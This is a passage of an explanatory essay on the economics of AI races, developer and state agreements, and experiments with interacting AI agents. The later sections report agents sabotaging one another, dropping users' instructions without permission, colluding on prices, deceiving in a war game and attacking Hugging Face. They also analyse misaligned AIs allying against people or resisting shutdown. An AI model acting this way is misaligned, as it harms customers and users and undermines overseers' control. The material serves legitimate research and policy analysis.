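The model also gives no value to speed. If powerful AI could cure diseases, more people would die with each year of delay, and some risk might be worth taking. In 2020, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts published a model in which developers copy the most successful strategy. Under some conditions, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off taking precautions. But when the risk is low enough, fast development is better for the group, and rules that slow it down do harm.

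Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh object to the idea of a race itself. They warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could lead governments and companies to cut corners and make cooperation harder, even if no race was under way. The model partly supports their warning, because in it anything that raises enmity also raises the risk.

Whether the benefits of competition outweigh this danger depends on how much risk the competition adds. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, an extra risk of one in 550 each year would, on average, cancel the whole $183 billion that American consumers gain from AI. If gains to businesses and to people in other countries made the total ten times as large, the extra risk would have to be one in 55 to cancel it. But users would still have most of these gains if developers competed a little more slowly, so the extra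 risk should be compared only with the gains from the additional speed.

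## Agreements among AI developers and among states

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others to do so first. An agreement could solve this problem. Since 2024, companies and governments have proposed several agreements about AI and signed a few. Some would reduce danger, some would keep one group of countries ahead of another, and some would settle in advance who shares in the profits.

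### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an *entente* of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own, since it could make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wanted democracies to get ahead of their adversaries, at least temporarily, by building AI quickly and denying them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred joining to competing.

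This alliance against outsiders would eventually let them in. How plausible that is depends on what the members have to share. They lose little by sharing a new medicine, because it can help another country at little extra cost. But their military superiority disappears if everyone has the same weapons. The members therefore have a reason to share medicines widely and keep the weapons to themselves.

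Amodei's essay doesn't specify what each member would get or who would decide. For now, the likely members need each other. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips, and American companies train the leading models. Each could insist on a good share before contributing. But if advanced AI later helped the United States build what it now buys, its allies would have to rely on its goodwill. An ally that expects this would do better to ask now for company shares or data centres on its own soil than to ask for a promise of later benefits.

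The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that if the United States and China race to build AI as capable as people, "the only winners will be machines". He argues that nobody knows how to control such AI, so the country that built it first would lose along with everyone else. He wants each country to restrict such AI at home for its own safety, while continuing to build AI tools that people can control.

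Many supporters of a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from this assumption in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that it also makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose for good may start a war before that happens, developers in a hurry may lose control of their AI, and whoever controls it may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

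They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose two states can share AI worth 100 peacefully or race for all of it. If both hold back, each gets 50. Any race may end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise, a state that races alone gets everything, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

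| Risk of disaster in a race | If the rival holds back: hold back / race | If the rival races: hold back / race | Holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 / 70 | 0 / 35 | never better |
| 60% | 50 / 40 | 0 / 20 | 33% |
| 90% | 50 / 10 | 0 / 5 | 89% |

With a 30% risk, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each expects 35 instead of 50. With a 60% risk, they are in a trust dilemma, and a state should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Inspections could give it that confidence. With a 90% risk, a state should hold back unless it is almost certain that its rival will race.

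*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, even if developers can control their AI. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk, so a government that puts it at 30% will race even if the true risk is 90%.

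### Slowing down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which didn't commit their employers to anything. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*, the signatories acknowledged that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

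Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

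Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither reply committed a company to slowing down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

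The new plan keeps part of the entente. Amodei still wants to deny China advanced chips, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it behind. But as in the race model, a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. Denying China chips could therefore make American developers more careful but also make an agreement with China less likely.

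At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly developers can use AI to build better AI. He still opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. If he is right about the risks, the two states in the table are in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone won't stop them from racing.

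Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses an advanced new model to help build the next one, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei, its CEO, recommends 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait makes sense for a company that bears the cost alone. In the earlier example of two developers, the one that is behind loses 300 a month in profit to its rival. If each day of waiting put a developer a day behind, 14 days would cost it 140, and 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would cost it 750. If both waited, neither would lose customers to the other.

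Companies sometimes hold back for longer on their own. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says the delay freed people to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

The evaluators have started work as well. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Others doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points to personal links between one of METR's funders and Anthropic. According to the article, Anthropic is also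 paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to judge its client leniently.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee all of this. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI.

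The accord isn't legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still meet its commitment.

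In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord still carries no legal penalty for missing a deadline, but public dates make it easier for employees, customers and lawmakers to notice when a company misses one.

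The United States and China also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent wanted the talks to cover how to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

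A direct line between two governments for reporting incidents needs little enforcement, because neither wants a war started by a malfunctioning program. An agreement to keep people in control of military decisions is harder to rely on. If weapons worked faster without people, each side would have a reason to break the agreement, and the other could hardly tell whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

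### Restraint that customers pay for

Developers who agree to slow down may help themselves at their customers' expense. In the earlier example, two developers each spend 400 to release a model two months sooner, and neither gets ahead. The new model is worth 80 a month to users and 20 a month to the two developers together. If the developers agree not to rush, they save 800 and lose 40, while users lose 160. The table compares this with a case in which rushing costs each developer only 50. In the last row, the delay also reduces by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost outsiders 50,000.

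| Effect of an agreement not to rush | Developers | Users | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing costs each developer 400 | +760 | −160 | 0 | +600 |
| Rushing costs each developer 50 | +60 | −160 | 0 | −100 |
| Rushing costs each developer 50, and delay reduces risk | +60 | −160 | +500 | +400 |

The developers gain in every row, so their support for an agreement doesn't show that it creates a surplus.

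The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as such an agreement. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to The Indian Express, they accept that a company may choose on its own to slow down, but object to a joint slowdown because it could leave them with fewer improvements for the same price. This harm corresponds to the users' loss of 160 in the example.

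Smaller competitors may lose too. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes compulsory evaluators as a classic way to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic had reached by August. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $500 million a year, though the start-up could presumably hire someone cheaper. The French developer Mistral has accused some large companies of using the moment to consolidate their position. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

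Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the related complaint that Amodei's September essay left out companies' liability for the harm their products do. Large companies can easily afford audits, it argues, but liability would cost them more. Amodei's November essay partly answers this. As thezvi quotes it, the essay says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

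Supporters of joint restraint reply that safety is a shared good. Suppose a method for controlling AI agents costs 30 to develop and is worth 10 to each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but if they share the cost, they gain 20 together. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition. That would be true if a catastrophe would destroy more output than the delay would prevent, but the developers and their critics disagree about whether it would.

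Sharing knowledge is easier to defend than coordinating the pace of development, because it doesn't make customers wait longer for products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by American regulators that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption from the law. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have nevertheless sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

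Even joint work on safety can exclude competitors. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral gives the example of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic's partners used the model Mythos to repair their software. At first, only the project's members had access to Mythos.

A common safety standard can also discourage companies from exceeding it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. AI developers who set their standards together could likewise agree not to exceed them.

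If a legislature limited the speed of AI development, users would wait just as long for better models as they would under the same limit set by developers. But lawmakers also answer to users and to outsiders who bear the risk, so they have more reason than developers to consider everyone's losses. They might still listen mostly to a few large companies, which are better organised than millions of subscribers.

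### Promises to share the gains

Rivals have less to fight over if they agree in advance how to share the gains. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they make later. The share a company gives away would rise with its profit as a percentage of world output.

Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year. A company promises to give away 10% of any annual profits between 1% and 5% of world output, and 40% of any profits above 5%. If it earns $60 billion in a year, it owes nothing. If it earns $10 trillion, it owes 10% of $4 trillion plus 40% of $5 trillion, which is $2.4 trillion, or about $300 for every person on earth.

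The promise is cheap to make early, because few companies will ever earn that much. A company with a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning the $10 trillion gives up $240 million on average. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the company may get goodwill from the public and its employees in return.

Whether such promises also make the contest less wasteful depends on who gets the money and whether the winner pays. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, with m at 1:

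| Promise | Each rival spends | Each rival nets | The public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The winner pays the loser 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| The winner pays the loser 25, but there is only an even chance that he keeps his word | 18.75 | 31.25 | 0 |
| The winner pays the public 25 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 25 |

A payment to the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing, so both rivals spend less and come out ahead. Even an unreliable promise of such a payment helps. A payment to the public also reduces spending but leaves the rivals worse off, so they need some other reason to agree to it, such as goodwill or the threat of a tax.

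A promise to pool profits helps rivals most, but it is also the promise that the law restricts most. Companies that pool their profits have less reason to compete for customers, and in 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had pooled theirs. Owning shares in a rival can have a similar effect. Microsoft, which also develops its own AI, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral, so it would gain if OpenAI won. That gives Microsoft less reason to spend heavily on beating OpenAI, but also less reason to compete with it on price.

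These promises are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has little to gain from sharing, and after it wins, it would rather keep everything. A court can enforce a contract against a company still within its reach, though the company may try to move its profits to a subsidiary or country that the contract doesn't cover. If the winner had a decisive military advantage, which is the case where there would be most to share, no court could make it pay.

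The terms can also change before any payment is due. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025, it abolished the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. Officials in California and Delaware reviewed the change and did not block it. The nonprofit probably does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it may get much less if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the caps were designed for.

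OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter. If another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise could prevent a lot of wasteful spending, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to later agreements, including what it would receive for its help.

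States have the same problem, but there is no court above them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing part of the money that AI earns. These options differ in how much the recipient has to trust the giver. A country that receives computers can keep using them even if the giver changes its mind, whereas a supplier can cut off access to an AI system overnight. A share of future earnings depends on the payer's willingness to keep paying every year.

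In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another approach, in which private companies would develop AGI under government rules and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Shareholders have a legal claim to part of the profits, so they rely less on anyone's generosity. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it went public in November 2026. But buyers pay a price that already reflects the profits investors expect, and people with no savings get nothing. Foreign shareholders must also trust the company's home government not to seize their shares.

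The entente would share AI with supportive countries mostly by offering them access to it. The coalition could withdraw that access from any country that stopped supporting its strategy, which would make the arrangement useful to the coalition and risky for a country to depend on.

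## When AI agents ally, fight, trade and collude

People negotiated all of those agreements, but AI agents have begun to deal with one another directly. Researchers have put agents into games, markets and shared projects to see how they treat each other. The agents often cooperate, and sometimes their cooperation harms everyone else.

### How learning agents formed alliances

In 2020, Hughes and colleagues studied agents that were small neural networks. The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and coming to favour the ones that had earned more reward.

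Suppose that all but two of the players in a game have settled on how they will play. The remaining two each get R if they cooperate with each other and P if neither cooperates. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the other gets T. The two face an *alliance dilemma* if R is greater than both P and S, and each has a reason not to cooperate. The reason can be greed (T is greater than R) or fear (P is greater than S).

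Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with a fixed total payoff, and 54% of them contained an alliance dilemma. They tried 11 strategies for the third player in each game and counted the game if any of them produced a dilemma, so the 54% is a generous count.

In the Matching game, two players facing a stubborn third can get 1/2 each by switching together, but the learning agents almost always ended up with 1/3 each. If an agent's partner switches with probability x, switching yields x/2 on average, while staying yields x/2 + (1 − x)/3. Staying yields more unless the partner is certain to switch, so both agents gradually learn to stay.

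Greed hurt the agents even more in a game called Odd One Out, where a player who picks differently from the other two wins the whole unit. Each agent learned to pick differently from the stubborn player, but when both did, he was the odd one out and won everything. If each had matched his pick three quarters of the time, each would have averaged 3/8 of a unit.

Hughes and colleagues then tested whether contracts would help, using a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn either gives one to another player or throws one away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, which tied players share. Two players who exchange chips can beat the third, but each would rather receive a chip than give one. Without contracts, the agents learned to throw all their chips away, which left a three-way tie.

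With contracts, each agent could propose a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner. If two proposals matched, the program made both agents carry out the agreed actions. Two agents that could sign contracts consistently shared the prize and left nothing for a third that could not. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners, and agents that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

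In a later version, agents could break their promises, but an agent that didn't do what it had promised within six turns lost 1, an amount equal to the whole prize. Agents can avoid the penalty by never signing a contract, so during training the researchers often made them propose contracts chosen at random. The agents then learned to keep their promises and formed alliances, though they exchanged fewer chips than when the program enforced every contract.

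Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips, which rises from zero once agents can sign contracts, to a country's gross domestic product, though they warn that the model is only a toy. But the players share a prize of 1 however many chips change hands. The contracts only transfer 1/3 from the outsider to the two who sign, so a lot of trade can take place without producing any surplus.

### Deals that nobody enforces

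Agents built on language models can negotiate in ordinary language. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had them play a war game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. The first to do so wins. Players can negotiate privately and send troops to help each other, but nothing forces them to keep a deal.

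The researchers ran more than 1,100 games. In 82 of them, a person played against three AI agents. The 40 people who took part were students and staff from the researchers' university. AI agents then took the person's place in games with the same starting positions. The table compares the people with a mixture of six AI models and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six.

| | People | Mixture of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
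|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | unknown | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder than the agents and rarely promised troops. O'Neill and colleagues call people significantly less reliable than the agents, but the difference in agreements kept is statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also deceived its partners more often than the mixture of models did. The researchers identified deception from the agents' written reasoning, which they didn't have for people.

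They then changed the instructions of one agent at a time, over 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| It deals with only one partner | 16.7% |
| It bargains more aggressively | 30.9% |
| It asks for more troops | 30.9% |
| It deceives when useful | 32.7% |

An agent that couldn't negotiate did much worse, and deception helped. Agents that dealt with a single partner kept 77.0% of their agreements, up from 70.6% before the change. Their win rate fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

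None of these changes could raise the total number of wins, because each game has only one winner. An agent that wins more often by deceiving others takes the extra wins from them. If all four players became equally deceptive, each could still win no more than a quarter of the games on average. A developer who trained agents to win this game would teach them to take a larger share of a fixed total, and the agents might bring the same habits to negotiations where honesty creates value.

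### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described experiments in which several of its Claude models worked in the same place. In one, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Only one version could be in use, so the three tasks were incompatible.

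Every model that Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and agreed to stop, and they often asked for a person to decide.

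With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of the episodes ended in such a truce. But in some of these, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, since they can also use force more quickly.

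Suppose the finished program is worth 100 to whichever user gets the language they asked for, and each hour of sabotage wastes 20. A four-hour fight leaves 20, while a truce after one hour leaves 80 if the users then quickly choose a language. The truce saves the 60 that three more hours of sabotage would have wasted. The choice of language only transfers value from one user to the other. If the users had talked before they gave their instructions, they would have kept all 100.

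In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language gave the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result. A fair test could create new output, because the users would get a better program. But one agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losing agents also gave up their users' instructions without asking permission, so we can't count their agreement as the users' consent.

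Another experiment came closer to a pure contest. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The extra requests didn't get more work done. Like soldiers, they could only improve one agent's chances by reducing the others'.

### Agents that keep prices high

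Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them 10. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a market, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to their cost.

When the agents could send private messages, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents watched the public price list and matched each other's prices to the penny.

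The agent did not count the customers in "everyone." Suppose 100 people buy at a price of 10, but only 70 buy at 16. Those 70 pay 420 more in total, which is a transfer to the sellers. The other 30 would have gained 3 each on average by buying at 10, so customers lose another 90 that no one receives. The sellers gain 420, customers lose 510, and the total falls by 90. A price war wastes nothing in this example, because lowering the price destroys nothing.

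Sellers can keep prices high without talking if each expects a price cut to provoke another. Suppose two sellers share a profit of 420 a day equally. If one cuts its price slightly, it takes nearly all the customers and gains about 210 on the first day. But if the other then cuts its price to 10 and keeps it there, the first seller makes 210 a day less than it did before the price cuts. With eight sellers, each makes only 52.5 a day, so one that undercuts the rest gains about 367.5 on the first day, and seven days of low prices would be needed to cancel that gain.

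Collusion should therefore be harder with more sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments confirm this. Collusion should be easier when sellers notice price cuts quickly. Software that checks prices every minute leaves almost no time to profit from undercutting.

Simpler programs had already learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Calvano and colleagues (2020), whose programs did this using *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

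Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different goods without communicating. Specialising can also lower costs, so whether this harms customers depends on what happens to prices. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which an online marketplace and its sellers each separately learned to exploit weaknesses in customers' AI shopping agents.

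Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between sellers, so it may not cover programs that collude without exchanging messages, by responding to each other's public prices. Regulators could instead look at results, such as prices that stay far above cost even though several sellers could afford to undercut each other. But they would need to know the sellers' costs, and high prices can have other causes.

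### Working on something together

Agents can also cooperate to produce something. Anthropic gave 45 agents the job of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They could share ideas on a forum and check each other's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, separate agents each searched an assigned part of the software. These are the results with Claude Mythos Preview:

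| | Coordinating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, counting only the core of each project | about 5 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens as the separate agents and could search anywhere. About half of the flaws they found lay outside the core code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the coordinating agents gained from working together and how much from choosing where to look. Finding out would require separate agents that could also search everywhere.

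Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, so the two methods together found 275. If the projects' maintainers repair these flaws, the agents will have created new output.

Finding flaws is easy to divide up because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another agent's work. Anthropic also asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents built on two older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents built on Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and got most of their work into the finished game.

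Agents can also fail to combine what they know. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents had no conflict of interest, so they lost output they could have created by sharing what they knew.

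### Would AIs ally against people?

The most serious worry is that AIs might cooperate to take control from people. Suppose several AIs are about equally capable and all *misaligned*, meaning that they have goals their developers didn't intend. One proposal is to play them off against each other. Their goals probably differ from one another's too, so people could reward each AI for reporting the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the AIs would join forces instead.

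AI agents that are misaligned with each other can still ally, just as Serbia and Bulgaria did despite wanting different things. Each only needs to prefer a share of what people control to what it has now.

But the AIs would then have to divide their winnings. Suppose people control resources worth 100, and two AIs that rebel together have a 60% chance of taking them. If they fail, they get nothing. An AI that stays loyal gets 20.

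| What the AIs expect after winning | Average gain from rebelling | If loyalty is worth 20 | If people will replace the AI anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal split, worth 50 to each | 30 | Rebel | Rebel |
| A fight that leaves each with 25 on average | 15 | Stay loyal | Rebel |

If the AIs can't trust each other to share the spoils, each does better by staying loyal to people. A weaker AI has even more reason to stay loyal, because the stronger one could turn on it once people were out of the way, as in the coalitions that expel their members. But this protects people only if the AI benefits from loyalty. An AI that expects its developer to delete it has little to lose by joining even an untrustworthy ally.

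AIs might find it easier than people to trust each other. They could let each other inspect their programs, or jointly build a new AI that pursues both their goals. But even developers struggle to predict what a large neural network will do, and an AI could hide a copy of itself that hadn't agreed to anything.

Copies of the same model might think so alike that they can act together without negotiating or even exchanging messages. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started a project at the same time, 18 gave their version of it the same name. But the three agents that sabotaged each other were also copies of one model, and conflicting instructions were enough to make them rivals.

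The pricing agents show that AIs can cooperate against outsiders, but their gains were easy to divide because each seller kept the profit from its own customers. Each could also respond in the next round if another undercut it. A takeover would produce one large prize, and there might be no next round. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted against an outsider, but they all came from one developer, so the attack is weak evidence about AIs with different goals.

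In a comment on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, one reader suggests that partly aligned AIs, which share some of people's goals, would form a coalition around humanity, and misaligned AIs might then form an opposing one. Partly aligned AIs would lose something they value if people lost control, so people would have to offer them less to keep them loyal.

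*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even misaligned AI would be much more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. The argument relies on patterns among groups that can hurt each other, so it is least reassuring about AIs too strong for people to resist.

### Giving AIs contracts and property

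If an AI rebels because it has nothing to lose, one remedy is to give it something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Their argument, first published in 2024, assumes only that AIs have goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious or can suffer.

Salib and Goldstein consider misaligned AIs with roughly human abilities, which might win a conflict with people but couldn't be sure of winning. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer wants to replace it with one that serves the company better, and the police and courts would support the company if the AI resisted. The developer gets most of the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the AI fights back.

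Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack, which for humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, or leave the other alone. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side attacks, the attacker gains 2,000 and the other side loses 3,000, so 2,000 is transferred and 1,000 is wasted. If both attack, 4,000 is wasted.

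The threat of legal penalties wouldn't deter the AIs, because they already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only protective rights, such as a right not to be deleted, under which developers could still make the AIs work for them. In one version, AIs that obey get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Both sides accept this, because the AIs would get only 1,000 from fighting and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

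This works only if humans can give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. They can, because they start from the 5,000 that an attack on peaceful AIs would bring. If that attack were worth 3,999, they couldn't do both. Protective rights are mainly a transfer, so humans would always be tempted to take them back, and AIs that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

Contracts between people and AIs could create new output. For example, people might give an AI computing time in exchange for a new cancer drug. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. But courts can enforce many small contracts, and the prospect of further trade gives each side a reason to preserve the other.

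Suppose trade adds 100 a year to each side's payoff, and there is a 98% chance each year that it will continue. On average, trade is then worth 5,000 to each side, and peace is worth 8,000:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | 8,000 / 8,000 |

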